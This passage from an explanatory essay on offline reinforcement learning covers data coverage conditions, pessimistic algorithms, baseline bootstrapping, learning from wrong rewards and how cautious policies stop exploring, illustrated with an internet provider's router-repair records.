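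Finally, the bound assumes that the data include a reward for each step. Many logs record only the outcome of the whole run, such as whether a patient recovered. Ren and Xie prove that when logs record only a noisy total for each run, learning needs about H times as many runs, so 20 steps could require about 20 times as many. If a run counts as a success only when every step succeeds, learning can take on the order of 2ᴴ runs even when the concentrability coefficient is small. For example, if a combination lock has 20 steps with two options each and only one combination works, random attempts succeed about once in a million runs, and it's impossible to tell from a failure which step was wrong.

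### Covering every policy or one good policy

Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value can fail even when the data cover the best policy almost perfectly. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions. The good action has an average reward of 1 and all but one of the records, while the bad action has an average reward of 0 and a single record. With normally distributed noise (standard deviation 1), the bad action's one result beats the good action's average at least 7.5% of the time. More records of the good action don't help, because the error comes from the bad one.

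Choosing the highest estimate therefore requires *all-policy coverage*, which means a small concentrability coefficient for every candidate. The provider can then evaluate any candidate and find one close to the best. But all-policy coverage is impossible for some tasks. If each sequence of 20 two-way choices leads to a different final state, there are about a million final states. No matter how anyone collects the data, at least one of these states makes up at most a millionth of the records for the last step, so the policy that leads there has a coefficient of at least a million.

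*Single-policy coverage* requires a small coefficient for only one good policy. Pessimistic algorithms, which treat rarely recorded actions as bad, can then find a policy nearly as good as that one. For a single decision, Chen and colleagues show that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to C*/ε², where C* is the best action's coefficient and ε is the acceptable shortfall. If the best action makes up 1% of the records, C* is 100.

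Data collected by a policy always cover that policy, with a coverage coefficient of 1. Data from a cautious baseline are therefore enough to learn a policy about as good as the baseline, but learning a better one requires that the baseline also visited the states and took the actions that the better policy would use.

### When features stand in for visits

Most real tasks have far too many states to visit them all. A model can generalize between states by describing them with *features*, or measured properties. In a linear model, the value is a weighted sum of the features, so the data only has to be enough to determine the weights.

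Suppose the provider can change a router's radio channel, update its driver, or do both. Each change is a feature with a value of 1 if the software makes it and 0 otherwise. In half the records the software changed only the channel, which saved 10 minutes of downtime on average, and in the other half it updated only the driver, which saved 20. The target policy makes both changes together. No record contains that combination, so the policy's concentrability coefficient is infinite. A linear model still predicts a saving of 30 minutes by adding the two savings.

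For linear models, Jiang and Xie give a measure that replaces the concentrability coefficient:

mᵀ Σ⁻¹ m

where m is the target policy's average feature vector and Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data, with φ the feature vector of each record. In this example it equals 1 divided by the share of channel-only records, plus 1 divided by the share of driver-only records. That gives 2 + 2, or 4, so the provider needs about four times as many records as if it had tried both changes together. If only 1% of the records were driver updates, the measure would be about 101. With none it would be infinite, because the data would contain nothing about the driver's weight. The data must therefore cover the directions in which the features vary, but not every combination.

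The prediction depends on the linear model being accurate. If the new driver fails on the new channel, making both changes could cause an hour of downtime instead of saving 30 minutes. The model would still fit every record perfectly, because each record contains only one change.

Over many steps, feature coverage can fail even when the linear model is exactly right. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier results of this kind. One is from *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade), and another shows that learning can be impossible with only two states and unlimited data.

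A small example shows how this can happen. Let γ be 0.9. The first state pays nothing and leads to the second, which pays an unknown reward r at every step forever. The second state is worth 10r and the first is worth 9r. A single feature, equal to 0.9 in the first state and 1 in the second, describes both values exactly with a weight of 10r. Now suppose the records cover only decisions in the first state, because a technician always takes over in the second. They cover the only feature there is, but for any weight θ the Bellman equation becomes

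0.9θ = 0 + 0.9 × θ

which is true whatever θ is. The records can't show whether the second state is valuable or worthless. Completeness fails here, because the equation for the second state would take most candidate weights outside the linear model.

### When a correct model and good coverage still fail

Foster and colleagues prove that realizability and a small concentrability coefficient aren't enough for learning, even if the coefficient is small for every policy. Covering only one good policy is a weaker condition, so it isn't enough either.

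Their example involves a single choice between two actions. Ignoring discounting, the first earns a known 3/8 per step. The second leads to one of many intermediate states, and from there to either a reward of 1 per step or no reward. The second action leads to the reward a quarter of the time in one version of the problem, which makes the first action better, and half the time in the other, which makes the second better.

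The difficulty is that the data also include intermediate states that no policy can reach. In the first version, half the intermediate states are reachable and a quarter of the visits to them lead to the reward, so the reward follows an eighth of all recorded visits. In the second version, a quarter are reachable and half of the visits to them lead to the reward, so the share is again an eighth. The unreachable states also produce matching totals across the two versions, because they lead to a final state whose reward is missing from the data.

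To tell the versions apart, the learner must work out which states are reachable, which takes repeated records of the same states. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of records must grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. If 60 yes-or-no readings describe a state, that cube root is about a million. This holds even though the learner has only two candidate value functions, one of which is exactly right, and no policy has a coefficient above 16.

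A second theorem requires the data to come from actual policies, which rules out the unreachable states. The number of records must then grow either with the number of states or exponentially with the coefficient or the length of the task. These are deliberately constructed worst cases. Foster and colleagues note that realizability and coverage of every policy are enough when each action always has the same result.

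Adding completeness solves the problem if the data cover every policy, but Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that it doesn't if the data cover only the best policy. In their example, the first choice leads to one of two branches that are equally valuable if every later action is the best one. In one branch, the records contain the best final action. In the other, the best final action is one of two that the records never contain, so the learner would have to guess. Knowing the best achievable value of each state doesn't reveal which branch is safe.

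The choice that leads to the safe branch also gives a slightly higher immediate reward, with a success rate of ½ + Δ instead of ½. The learner can detect this difference with about 1/Δ² records, or it can identify the branches from repeated records of the same states, which takes about √S records when there are S states. If Δ is 0.01 and S is very large, the learner needs at least on the order of 10,000 records, and more if the acceptable shortfall is small.

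The positive results for single-policy coverage avoid this problem through a stronger assumption. Jiang and Xie require the candidates to include the value function of every policy under consideration, while Liu and colleagues require only that of the best policy. Liu and colleagues also identify conditions that make learning possible again, such as a best action in each state that is clearly better than the others, or an objective that penalizes departures from a known reference policy. In either case, the learner must also be able to estimate values accurately. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022), earlier guarantees for pessimistic methods also needed completeness or a correct model of the environment.

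### Learning how to recover

Some systems run indefinitely and are judged by their average reward per step. A good policy for such a system may eventually spend all its time in a few states. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025) prove in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* that data from those states alone can be insufficient, however much there is.

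Their example has a good state that pays 1 per step and a bad state that pays nothing. In each state the system can stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave succeeds with probability 1/m in the good state and 1/T in the bad one. The best policy is to stay in the good state and try to leave the bad one. If the data contain m trials of each action in the good state and T of each in the bad state, there is about a 13% chance that no recorded attempt to leave succeeded in either state. Staying and leaving then look identical in the data, and a learner that guesses may try to leave the good state and stay in the bad one. It will eventually end up in the bad state and earn nothing from then on.

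Increasing m doesn't remove the risk, because leaving the good state becomes correspondingly rarer. These rare departures determine the average in a system that runs forever, though they would hardly matter in a short task that starts in the good state.

The learner therefore also needs data on states that the good policy only passes through on its way back. Zurek and colleagues prove that a limited amount is enough, roughly the square of the number of steps the good policy takes to return from the worst starting point. If the return takes 100 steps, the learner needs on the order of 10,000 records of the good policy's action in each such state, and this number barely changes with the accuracy required. A cautious policy that never enters the bad state collects none of these records.

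## Why offline learning treats unrecorded actions as bad

A single lucky record can mislead a learner that picks the action with the highest average result, as in the earlier example with two actions. This error becomes more likely as the number of rarely tried actions grows. Pessimism corrects it by lowering each estimate in proportion to its uncertainty.

Suppose the internet provider has records of 10,000 restarts, which fixed 60% of faults, and of five trials each of 20 other repairs. Each of those repairs actually fixes only 40% of faults, but has about a 9% chance of working in at least four of its five trials and so looking better than restarting. The chance that at least one of the 20 looks better is about 84%, and the learner would then adopt a repair that works much less often than restarting.

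*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) uses a model in which the estimate for any one action is as likely to be too high as too low. But the learner picks the action with the highest estimate, so that estimate tends to be too high. The paper calls this problem spurious correlation.

For a single decision, let q(a) be the true average reward of action a and q̂(a) its estimate. Let a* be the best action and â the one the learner picks. The learner's shortfall is then

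q(a*) − q(â) = [q(a*) − q̂(a*)] + [q̂(a*) − q̂(â)] + [q̂(â) − q(â)]

The first bracket is how far the estimate for the best action falls below its true value. It averages to zero, because which action is best doesn't depend on the data. The middle bracket can't be positive, because â has the highest estimate. The last bracket is how far the estimate for â exceeds its true value, and it can be large whenever some action has few records.

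Now suppose the learner subtracts a penalty Γ(a) from each estimate and picks the action with the highest value of L(a) = q̂(a) − Γ(a). The penalties must be large enough that, with high probability, every estimate is within Γ(a) of the truth. With L in place of q̂, the closing bracket can't be positive either, because L(â) is a lower bound on q(â). The opening bracket is at most 2Γ(a*), so

q(a*) − q(â) ≤ 2Γ(a*)

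Only the penalty for the best action remains in the guarantee. Having few records of the other actions doesn't weaken it, except that the penalties must be slightly larger for all the bounds to hold at once. In the example, a repair that worked five times out of five gets a lower bound of 0.22 when the provider splits a 5% chance of error among all 21 actions. Restarting has a lower bound of 0.58, so the learner still chooses it.

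The inequality also gives only a weak guarantee when the best action has few records. With ten reinstalls, as in the earlier example, the penalty for reinstalling is about 0.47 if both actions' estimates must be accurate in both directions with 95% confidence. The guarantee therefore allows a shortfall of up to twice that, or 0.94. Always restarting has a true shortfall of only 0.10, so a learner can meet the guarantee without ever choosing the better action.

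### Pessimistic value iteration

When a task has several steps, the learner must also account for uncertainty about what happens later. Jin, Yang and Wang's algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, does this by working backward from the last step. At each step it does the following for every state and action:

1. It estimates the value as the average recorded reward plus the average value, already calculated, of the states that followed.
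2. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty.
3. It limits the result to the possible range, which runs from zero to the number of steps left when each reward is at most 1.
4. In each state, it picks the action with the highest penalized value and passes that value back to the step before.

*Value iteration* is the standard name for this backward calculation without the penalty. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a simple penalty based on counts:

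Γ(s,a) = C · H · log(HSA/δ) / √n(s,a)

Here n(s,a) is how many times the data records action a in state s, H is the number of steps, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, δ is the permitted error probability, and C is a constant. A state-action pair with no records gets the same penalty as a pair with one, and that penalty normally exceeds the largest possible total reward. The unrecorded pair's estimated value therefore falls to zero, as if the action were known to be worthless.

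Suppose the software can restart a router or open a diagnostic mode. Restarting worked in 60% of 10,000 records. The software opened the diagnostic mode 400 times. It then gave up in 396 of those cases, which scores 0, and applied a patch in the other four, which worked every time. Without penalties, the diagnostic mode has an estimated value of 1.0, far above the 0.6 for restarting.

With a simplified penalty of 1/√n, where n is the number of records of an action, the patch is worth 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. Opening the diagnostic mode is worth that 0.5 minus a penalty of 0.05, or 0.45. Restarting is worth 0.59, so the software chooses to restart. It has 400 records of opening the diagnostic mode, but few of the patch that would make the mode useful. Eight successful patches out of eight would have been just enough to change its choice.

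Jin and colleagues prove that if the penalties cover the errors, the shortfall of the learned policy is at most

2 · Σₕ E_π*[ Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ]

where the sum runs over the steps h, and E_π* is an average over the states and actions that the best policy would meet. This is the single-decision inequality with one penalty for each step. The coverage of every other policy drops out for the same reason as before. A policy with few records can look bad under this rule when it is good, but it can't look good when it is bad.

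The least recorded step on the best policy's path largely determines the guarantee. Suppose the path has nine steps with 10,000 records each and one with 25. The ten values of 1/√n in the bound, where n is the number of records for a step, add up to 0.29, and the rare step accounts for 0.20. More records of the other nine steps could not bring the sum below 0.20.

The theorem applies however the actions were chosen, even if the policy changed as results arrived, as long as the rewards and next states came from the task itself. A log that combines several generations of software therefore qualifies if the task stayed the same.

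Pessimism also differs from imitation. If the earlier software had restarted half the time and reinstalled the other half, a pessimistic learner would have plenty of records of both and would choose to reinstall every time. Jin and colleagues point out that their algorithm can in this way outperform the policy that collected the data, since frequent records of bad actions do no harm.

For tasks with too many states to count, they give a feature-based version of the penalty, β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where φ describes the state and action, Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the records plus a small constant term, and β is a scaling factor. Like the earlier measure of feature coverage, it is large where the data contain little information about an action's features. If the data cover the best policy's features well, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded runs.

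Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound for these linear tasks. For any learning algorithm, there is a task and a dataset on which its expected shortfall is at least a constant multiple of the same sum of uncertainties, without the factor β. The gap between the upper and lower bounds depends on the number of features and steps. So in the worst case, no other algorithm does much better with the same dataset.

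### Pessimism with neural networks

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network estimates the value of every action, including actions with no records. Training fits the network to the recorded actions, but it calculates future value using the actions that the new policy would take. The new policy favors actions with high estimates, so it tends to choose actions that the network overestimates, and these errors then spread to the estimates for earlier steps. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) note in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with access to the environment would correct such an error by trying the action, which an offline learner can't do.

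Their method adds a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

α · (average value of actions the current policy favors − average value of recorded actions) + ½ · (average squared Bellman error)

The Bellman error measures how far the estimates are from satisfying the Bellman equation. The added term pushes down the values of actions that the policy favors and pushes up the values of actions in the data. These effects largely cancel where the policy mostly takes recorded actions, but where it favors unrecorded actions, their values fall. A larger α makes the method more cautious.

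Kumar and colleagues prove that for a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is a lower bound on its true value, though estimates for individual actions can still be too high. Using only the downward push would give a lower bound for every action, but a looser one for the policy as a whole. With more data, α can be smaller. The proofs assume that the data include at least one record of every action in each recorded state, which is the assumption most likely to fail after a cautious deployment.

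The method adds fewer than 20 lines of code to standard algorithms, and in their tests it often earned two to five times the total reward of earlier offline methods. It was also the only one to beat plain imitation on several realistic datasets recorded from people. Chen and colleagues describe a simpler related method that needs no neural network. It goes through the records one at a time, updating its value estimate for each state and action and subtracting a penalty each time.

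Too much caution can also prevent a learner from finding good policies, as Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) warn in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Subtracting a separate penalty for every state and action assumes that all the estimates are too high at once, which may contradict the data. For each candidate policy, they instead collect all the value functions that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation on the data. They score the policy by the lowest starting value that any of these functions gives, then choose the policy with the highest score.

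Xie and colleagues bound how far their learned policy can fall short of any comparison policy. Part of the shortfall comes from the comparison policy's visits to well-covered situations, and it shrinks as records accumulate. The rest comes from its visits elsewhere and is small only if the remaining value functions make similar predictions there. In linear tasks with few actions, the method needs fewer records than Jin and colleagues' method, by a factor of about the number of features. The version with the best guarantee is too slow for realistic problems, so Xie and colleagues also give a practical version with a somewhat weaker guarantee.

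### Falling back on the baseline

The methods so far assign a low value to poorly recorded actions. Another approach leaves the baseline's behavior unchanged wherever data are scarce. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) describes a learner that may change the policy only for pairs of state and action that occur in the data at least a threshold number of times.

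They start from an existing result on how many records make this unnecessary. Suppose the learner estimates the reward and transition probabilities directly from the data and finds the best policy for that estimated model. With probability at least 1 − δ, this policy falls short of the baseline by no more than ζ if every pair has at least

N = 8V² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) · ln( 2 · S · A · 2ˢ / δ )

records, where V is the largest possible value.

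Take a small task with 25 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and values up to 1. For a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the fraction is

8 / (0.1² × 0.05²) = 320,000

and the logarithm is about 25.6. Each pair therefore needs about 8.2 million records. With 100 pairs, that makes at least 820 million records for a problem that fits on a five-by-five grid.

Most of this number comes from the tolerance and the discount factor. Even without the term 2ˢ, the formula above would require about 2.7 million records for each pair. That term is there because an action might lead to any combination of states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduces its effect by rewriting each action as a series of steps, each with only two possible outcomes, so that the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it.

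Laroche and colleagues remove the requirement that every pair reach the threshold. For pairs below it, the learner follows the baseline in one of two ways. The copying variant gives each rarely recorded action the same probability as the baseline does. The capping variant may lower that probability but never raise it.

Suppose the provider's baseline chooses among three repairs at random, and only reinstalling has too few records.

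| Repair | Estimated cure rate | Baseline | Copying variant | Capping variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.60 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Change the radio channel | 0.65 | 15% | 95% | 100% |
| Reinstall (few records) | 0.50 | 5% | 5% | 0% |

Both variants move the probability they are free to reassign to the channel change, which has the highest estimate among the well-recorded repairs. The copying variant keeps reinstalling 5% of the time, while the capping variant stops because reinstalling looks worse in the few records of it. If those records had shown a cure rate of 0.90, the capping variant would have kept reinstalling 5% of the time, but no more often.

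Over the next 10,000 faults, the copying variant would record about 500 reinstalls and the capping variant none. Laroche and colleagues remark that the capping variant usually performs better, except perhaps when data is collected repeatedly, because it may then be better to keep exploring the rarely recorded pairs. Copying preserves only the exploration that the baseline already does, so if the baseline never reinstalls, neither variant will.

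Only the copying variant has a proof of safety. Its threshold is a setting that the user chooses, and the guaranteed tolerance follows from it:

ζ = (4V / (1−γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln( 2 · S · A · 2ˢ / δ ) ) − (estimated improvement over the baseline)

Guaranteeing a tolerance of 0.1 before knowing the estimated improvement requires about 33 million records for each changed pair, four times as many as before. Laroche and colleagues used thresholds of roughly 5 to 20 in their experiments. With a threshold of 20 in the task above, the formula allows a loss of about 128, although values can't exceed 1. The guarantee therefore rules out no possible loss at the thresholds people use, and the evidence for safety comes from tests in which researchers could measure the learned policy directly. Wienhöft and colleagues confirm that users treat the threshold as an adjustable setting because the theoretical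 number is too large.

### How the methods performed

Laroche and colleagues ran their main test on a five-by-five grid of states with four moves. A move went in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. For each setup, they generated 100,000 datasets, trained a policy on each, and measured the average score across all runs and across the worst 1%.

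A learner without pessimism improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced a disastrous policy, sometimes even from very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a large dataset might contain only one or two records of them, and lucky results misled the learner. The capping variant stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs. The copying variant performed slightly worse and was not quite safe on datasets of ten runs when its threshold was low.

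Laroche and colleagues then collected the data with a policy that moved at random, but kept the same baseline for the learner to fall back on. The learner without pessimism became safe with 100 runs. Much of the danger had come from gaps in the data, and broader data removed it without any change to the learner. The copying variant did slightly better than the capping one, which lost an advantage because a random policy's preferences contain no information about which actions are good.

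How much pessimism helps also depends on how good the baseline is. In randomly generated tasks with 50 states, a poor baseline was easy to improve, and the learner without pessimism was among the best in both average performance and safety. Both baseline-following variants were too conservative on small datasets. With a very good baseline, only these two variants avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. Caution is most valuable when the current policy is already good, because changing it then risks a larger loss for a smaller possible gain.

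In one of the tests, pessimism also defeated its purpose. One method chose the policy with the best result in the worst environment consistent with the data. On the grid, it learned to minimize uncertainty by staying near the center, where the data were most plentiful, without pursuing the goal.

In a helicopter simulation, the methods that cap or copy probabilities can't rely on exact counts, because the helicopter almost never returns to the same position and speed. Laroche and colleagues instead counted similar situations, using a neural-network version of the copying method. Standard deep learning performed much worse than the baseline. With their method, average performance improved even at a threshold of 1, and the worst 10% of runs improved at thresholds of 8 or more. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a limit on how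 far the new policy can depart from the baseline. This limit depends on the estimation error, so the probability of a moderately uncertain action can still change a little.

### Good behavior from wrong rewards

If pessimism keeps a policy close to the data, the data may shape the result more than the stated objective does. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by training policies on deliberately wrong rewards. They replaced the reward in each record with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1. They left the states and actions unchanged and measured the trained policies by the true reward.

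The researchers trained about 16,000 agents using five offline algorithms. Two of them, ATAC and PSPI, have been proven pessimistic. The others were conservative Q-learning, IQL, and the Decision Transformer, which treats learning as predicting the next action in a sequence. Fifteen datasets came from D4RL, a standard benchmark, and covered three simulated robots at different levels of skill. The researchers also created datasets for 15 robot-arm tasks from another benchmark, Meta-World. Each of these datasets contained ten runs of a scripted policy and 100 runs of the same policy with random noise.

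One of the robots, the hopper, has to move forward quickly on one leg without falling. Agents trained on wrong rewards often scored well above both the policy that collected the data and a policy trained to imitate it. Some outscored agents trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this. On the robot-arm tasks, ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards usually matched or beat imitation, including on test goals that were not in the training data.

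Li and colleagues attribute this to how the records end. The simulator stops a hopper run when the robot falls, so the data contain nothing about what follows a fall. A pessimistic learner assigns the worst possible value to situations without data and therefore learns to avoid falling. Suppose every recorded reward is zero, the discount factor is 0.99, and the learner assigns a reward of −1 to every step outside the data. A run that stays within the data forever is worth 0, and one that leaves after 100 steps is worth about −37. The learner therefore learns to stay upright, even though the recorded rewards don't distinguish standing from falling.

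"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" uses the term "survival instinct" for the tendency of pessimistic algorithms to stay within the data. It proves that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximizing the recorded reward while almost never leaving the support of the data. This requires looking ahead as well as imitating recorded actions, because an action that is common in the data can still lead to states with no recorded actions. If most policies that stay within the data are good, a wrong reward does little damage.

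The effect disappeared where this condition failed. Every run of another robot, the half-cheetah, lasts 1,000 steps, so bad runs are as long as good ones. Half-cheetah agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policy that collected the data. Wrong rewards also generally gave worse results on hopper and walker datasets that mixed several policies, because agents could stay within the data in many ways, some of them poor. Results also varied by algorithm. Conservative Q-learning is a pessimistic method, but with wrong rewards it failed almost completely on the walker datasets.

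If the data contain only safe states and some policy can remain among them, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will stay in safe states with high probability, without a separate safety rule. Li and colleagues removed every record that involved a safety cost from a standard set of safety tasks, then ran ATAC and PSPI unchanged. The results were comparable to those of the best specialized method for each task, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle, where the agents still incurred substantial safety costs. An engineer can therefore make some systems safer by leaving harmful examples out of the data.

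The same results make benchmark scores harder to interpret. An algorithm can score well on the hopper without using the reward, so a good score doesn't show that it can pursue an objective. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control. Their measure divides the best achievable score by the gap between that score and the worst score obtained with a wrong reward. If the best score is 100 and the worst wrong-reward agent scores 80, the measure is 5. If that agent scores 20, the measure is 1.25, and a good score must depend much more on the reward.

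Pessimism also makes it harder to change a system's behavior by changing its objective. Li and colleagues warn that a pessimistic learner can reproduce social biases in its data and that relabeling the same records with a different reward may not correct them. If the policies that stay within the data are mostly bad, even the right reward won't produce good behavior. Changing the system's behavior may require collecting different data.

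### What pessimism can establish

The case for pessimism is strongest when the learner gets one dataset and one chance to choose. Laroche and colleagues give the examples of software on many devices that can't be updated quickly, and crops and medical treatments that take years to show results. A policy based on a lucky estimate could do harm during these delays. Leaving out a good but poorly recorded action also has a downside, but the available records don't distinguish that action from a bad one.

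Under the conditions of the theorems, the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. It can combine well-recorded actions from different runs, so it may be a policy that nobody has run before. The penalized value is also a lower bound on the policy's true value. If that bound exceeds the baseline's value, it certifies an improvement, provided the penalties are valid. In practice, engineers often choose the penalties for good performance instead, so they still need a separate test on new records, such as the one in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*.

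A pessimistic learner gives an unrecorded action a low value as a precaution, because the data don't show how well the action works. An engineer who later reads that value in the software might mistake it for a measurement and conclude that someone had tested the action and found it useless.

In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) notes that when the concentrability coefficient is infinite, no method can reliably find an improvement without further assumptions. Steier advises practitioners with poor coverage to report a range for a policy's value and postpone deployment until they can collect more data.

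Pessimism itself gives the learner no reason to collect those data. Jin and colleagues point out that the penalty in pessimistic value iteration is the bonus that exploring algorithms use, with its sign reversed. An exploring algorithm adds the uncertainty to an action's value because trying the action will reduce that uncertainty, whereas an offline learner subtracts it because the dataset is final. The offline guarantees assign no value to records that a policy would produce once it is running.

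## What happens when the cautious policy collects the next dataset

Most organizations that learn from records train a policy, run it for a while, add the new records to the old ones and train again. Under the lower-bound rule described earlier, each round records only the results of the chosen action, so that choice shapes the data for the next round. The guarantees for pessimism don't cover this effect.

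### Why only some errors get corrected

Suppose the internet provider chooses among three repairs, and its records for two of them are out of date. Updating the driver cured 90 of 100 faults when a driver bug was common, but it now cures 50%. Reinstalling cured 30 of 100 faults when the firmware version was defective, but it would cure 70% with the current version. Restarting still cures 60%, and the provider has 10,000 records of it. The software handles 1,000 faults per round and chooses repairs using the 95% lower bound from the earlier example. The table assumes that new outcomes match the true rates exactly.

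| Start of round | Bound for restart | Bound for driver update | Bound for reinstall | Software's choice | Cures in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.778 | 0.178 | Driver update | 500 |
| 2 | 0.588 | 0.499 | 0.178 | Restart | 600 |
| 3 | 0.588 | 0.499 | 0.178 | Restart | 600 |
| 10 | 0.591 | 0.499 | 0.178 | Restart | 600 |

Both outdated estimates are wrong by 40 percentage points, and each error leads to 100 fewer cures in every round it lasts. The error about driver updates disappears after one round, because using that repair produces 1,000 new records of it, but the error about reinstalling persists because the policy never collects a record that could correct it.

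Using an upper bound at the same confidence level wouldn't get reinstalling chosen either, because that bound is only 0.42. Exploring algorithms usually raise the confidence level as decisions accumulate, which slowly widens the interval for a neglected action until the algorithm tries it again. Banihashem and colleagues prove that when the confidence level is fixed, all but a few in a series of decision-makers can choose the worse action. This can happen even if they aren't all pessimistic and each judges each action differently, as long as their judgments stay within the intervals and there are enough initial data to narrow those intervals.

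*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) bounds what the lower-bound rule can lose when it keeps choosing as data arrive. Over T decisions among K actions, the expected regret is at most

T · √( 2 ln(K/δ) / m ) + 2T²δ

where m is the smallest number of initial records for any action and δ is a small error probability. A hundred times as many initial records makes the main term ten times smaller, but running the system longer doesn't reduce the loss per decision. In the paper's example of this loss, the least-recorded action starts with a lower average than a rival, and the rule then picks the rival every time.

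The same thing happens with neural networks. Two standard algorithms for controlling simulated robots, SAC and TD3, choose actions using an approximate lower bound on value. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019) calls the result "pessimistic underexploration". The policy concentrates on actions near the lower bound's peak, but only actions far from the peak could show that the peak is in the wrong place. If the policy instead uses an upper bound, it tries actions where the bound is too high, and the results bring the bound down. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) presents a method that lets engineers set one level of pessimism for estimating values and another for choosing actions. It also warns that optimistic exploration can be risky when nobody knows how large the overestimates are.

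In the capping variant of baseline bootstrapping, if each new policy becomes the next baseline, a poorly recorded action whose probability reaches zero stays at zero.

### When avoidance is permanent

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact condition for a greedy learner, which always picks the action with the highest estimated reward. Such a learner doesn't penalize uncertainty or try actions just to learn about them.

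The condition depends on what they call a decoy, an alternative set of average rewards that the learner considers possible. In a decoy, an action that is really inferior is the best one, and its average reward is the same as in reality. In the earlier two-repair example, restarting really cures 60% of faults and reinstalling cures 70%. In the decoy, restarting still cures 60%, but reinstalling cures only 50%. Restarts produce the same records in both cases, so a learner that believes the decoy and keeps restarting will never see anything to contradict it.

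If a decoy exists and the learner starts with one trial of each action, it has a positive probability of choosing the inferior action forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions. If no decoy exists, regret grows only logarithmically, whatever the initial data. For example, if the provider knew that the two cure rates add up to 130%, the learner could infer from restarts alone that reinstalling cures 70%, and it would switch.

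The probability of getting stuck that Slivkins and colleagues can guarantee is often tiny and shrinks exponentially as the number of actions grows, so their theorem doesn't show that getting stuck is likely. Their main result assumes a finite list of possible reward functions, though a partial version covers infinite lists. The main result also extends to decisions that depend on context and to tasks with several steps, where a decoy must match everything the learner would observe under the inferior policy.

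A decoy also makes a lower-bound rule fail, even though that rule isn't greedy in this sense. The reason is the same: the results of restarts are consistent with both sets of cure rates, whichever rule chose the restarts. A pessimistic rule can also get stuck because it can reject even the action with the best average.

Avoidance therefore lasts as long as four things remain true:

- The policy makes no random trials.
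- Nobody else supplies records of the avoided action.
- Records of other actions leave its value open.
- Some other action keeps a higher lower bound.

With the figures in the table above, the software would try reinstalling again only if the cure rates for restarting and updating the driver both fell to about 18%.

### The hot stove effect

Psychologists and organizational researchers studied this asymmetry in people before it became a concern for software. Jerker Denrell and James March named it the hot stove effect in 2001, after the idea that someone burned by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that estimates are biased downward even if a bad start leads to fewer further trials rather than none.

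In Denrell's example, the payoffs follow a normal distribution with a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two trials. If their average is positive, the learner takes ten more, and otherwise only one more. The learner then averages everything. The expected result is

−σ√k · (h − l) / ( √(2π) · (k + l) · (k + h) )

where σ is the standard deviation, k the number of initial trials, h the larger follow-up and l the smaller one. With k = 2, h = 10 and l = 1, this is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with a negative average.

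The bias comes from how much weight the initial trials keep in the average. If the two initial trials average +1, ten more with an expected total of zero bring the expected average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the initial trials average −1, a single further such trial leaves the expected average at −2/3. About 37% of learners who start with a positive average later turn negative, but only about 20% of those who start with a negative average turn positive.

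An ordinary average is biased here because the number of trials depends on the early results. Deciding the number of trials in advance removes the bias. Otherwise, the bias is larger when payoffs vary more, and it shrinks as trials accumulate. The bias reverses if bad results lead to more trials, as when an engineer investigates every failure.

Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, who trust small samples less because they combine the evidence with a correct prior belief about how likely different means are. If the true means vary around zero with a variance of 1, the average final belief across all these learners is exactly zero, so in this sense they are unbiased. A rational learner's current belief already includes any change that the learner could predict, so the plan for further trials can't shift the average belief up or down.

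Yet most of these learners end up with beliefs below zero: 53.4% when the payoffs have a variance of 1, and 57.7% when the variance is 5. Learners with negative beliefs usually have few trials, so their beliefs stay close to the prior mean of zero. Those with positive beliefs have more trials, so their beliefs can move further from zero. The many small underestimates therefore balance the fewer, larger overestimates. A manager who polled these learners would find that most rate the alternative as worse than average, even though each reasoned correctly.

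Denrell cites research that uses the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, and why bad product reviews last longer than good ones. An employer can likewise come to underrate a university's graduates by hiring fewer of them after a few disappointing hires. If a deployed system rarely uses an action because of its early results, the action's recorded average is probably too low.

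### Incomplete learning in pricing

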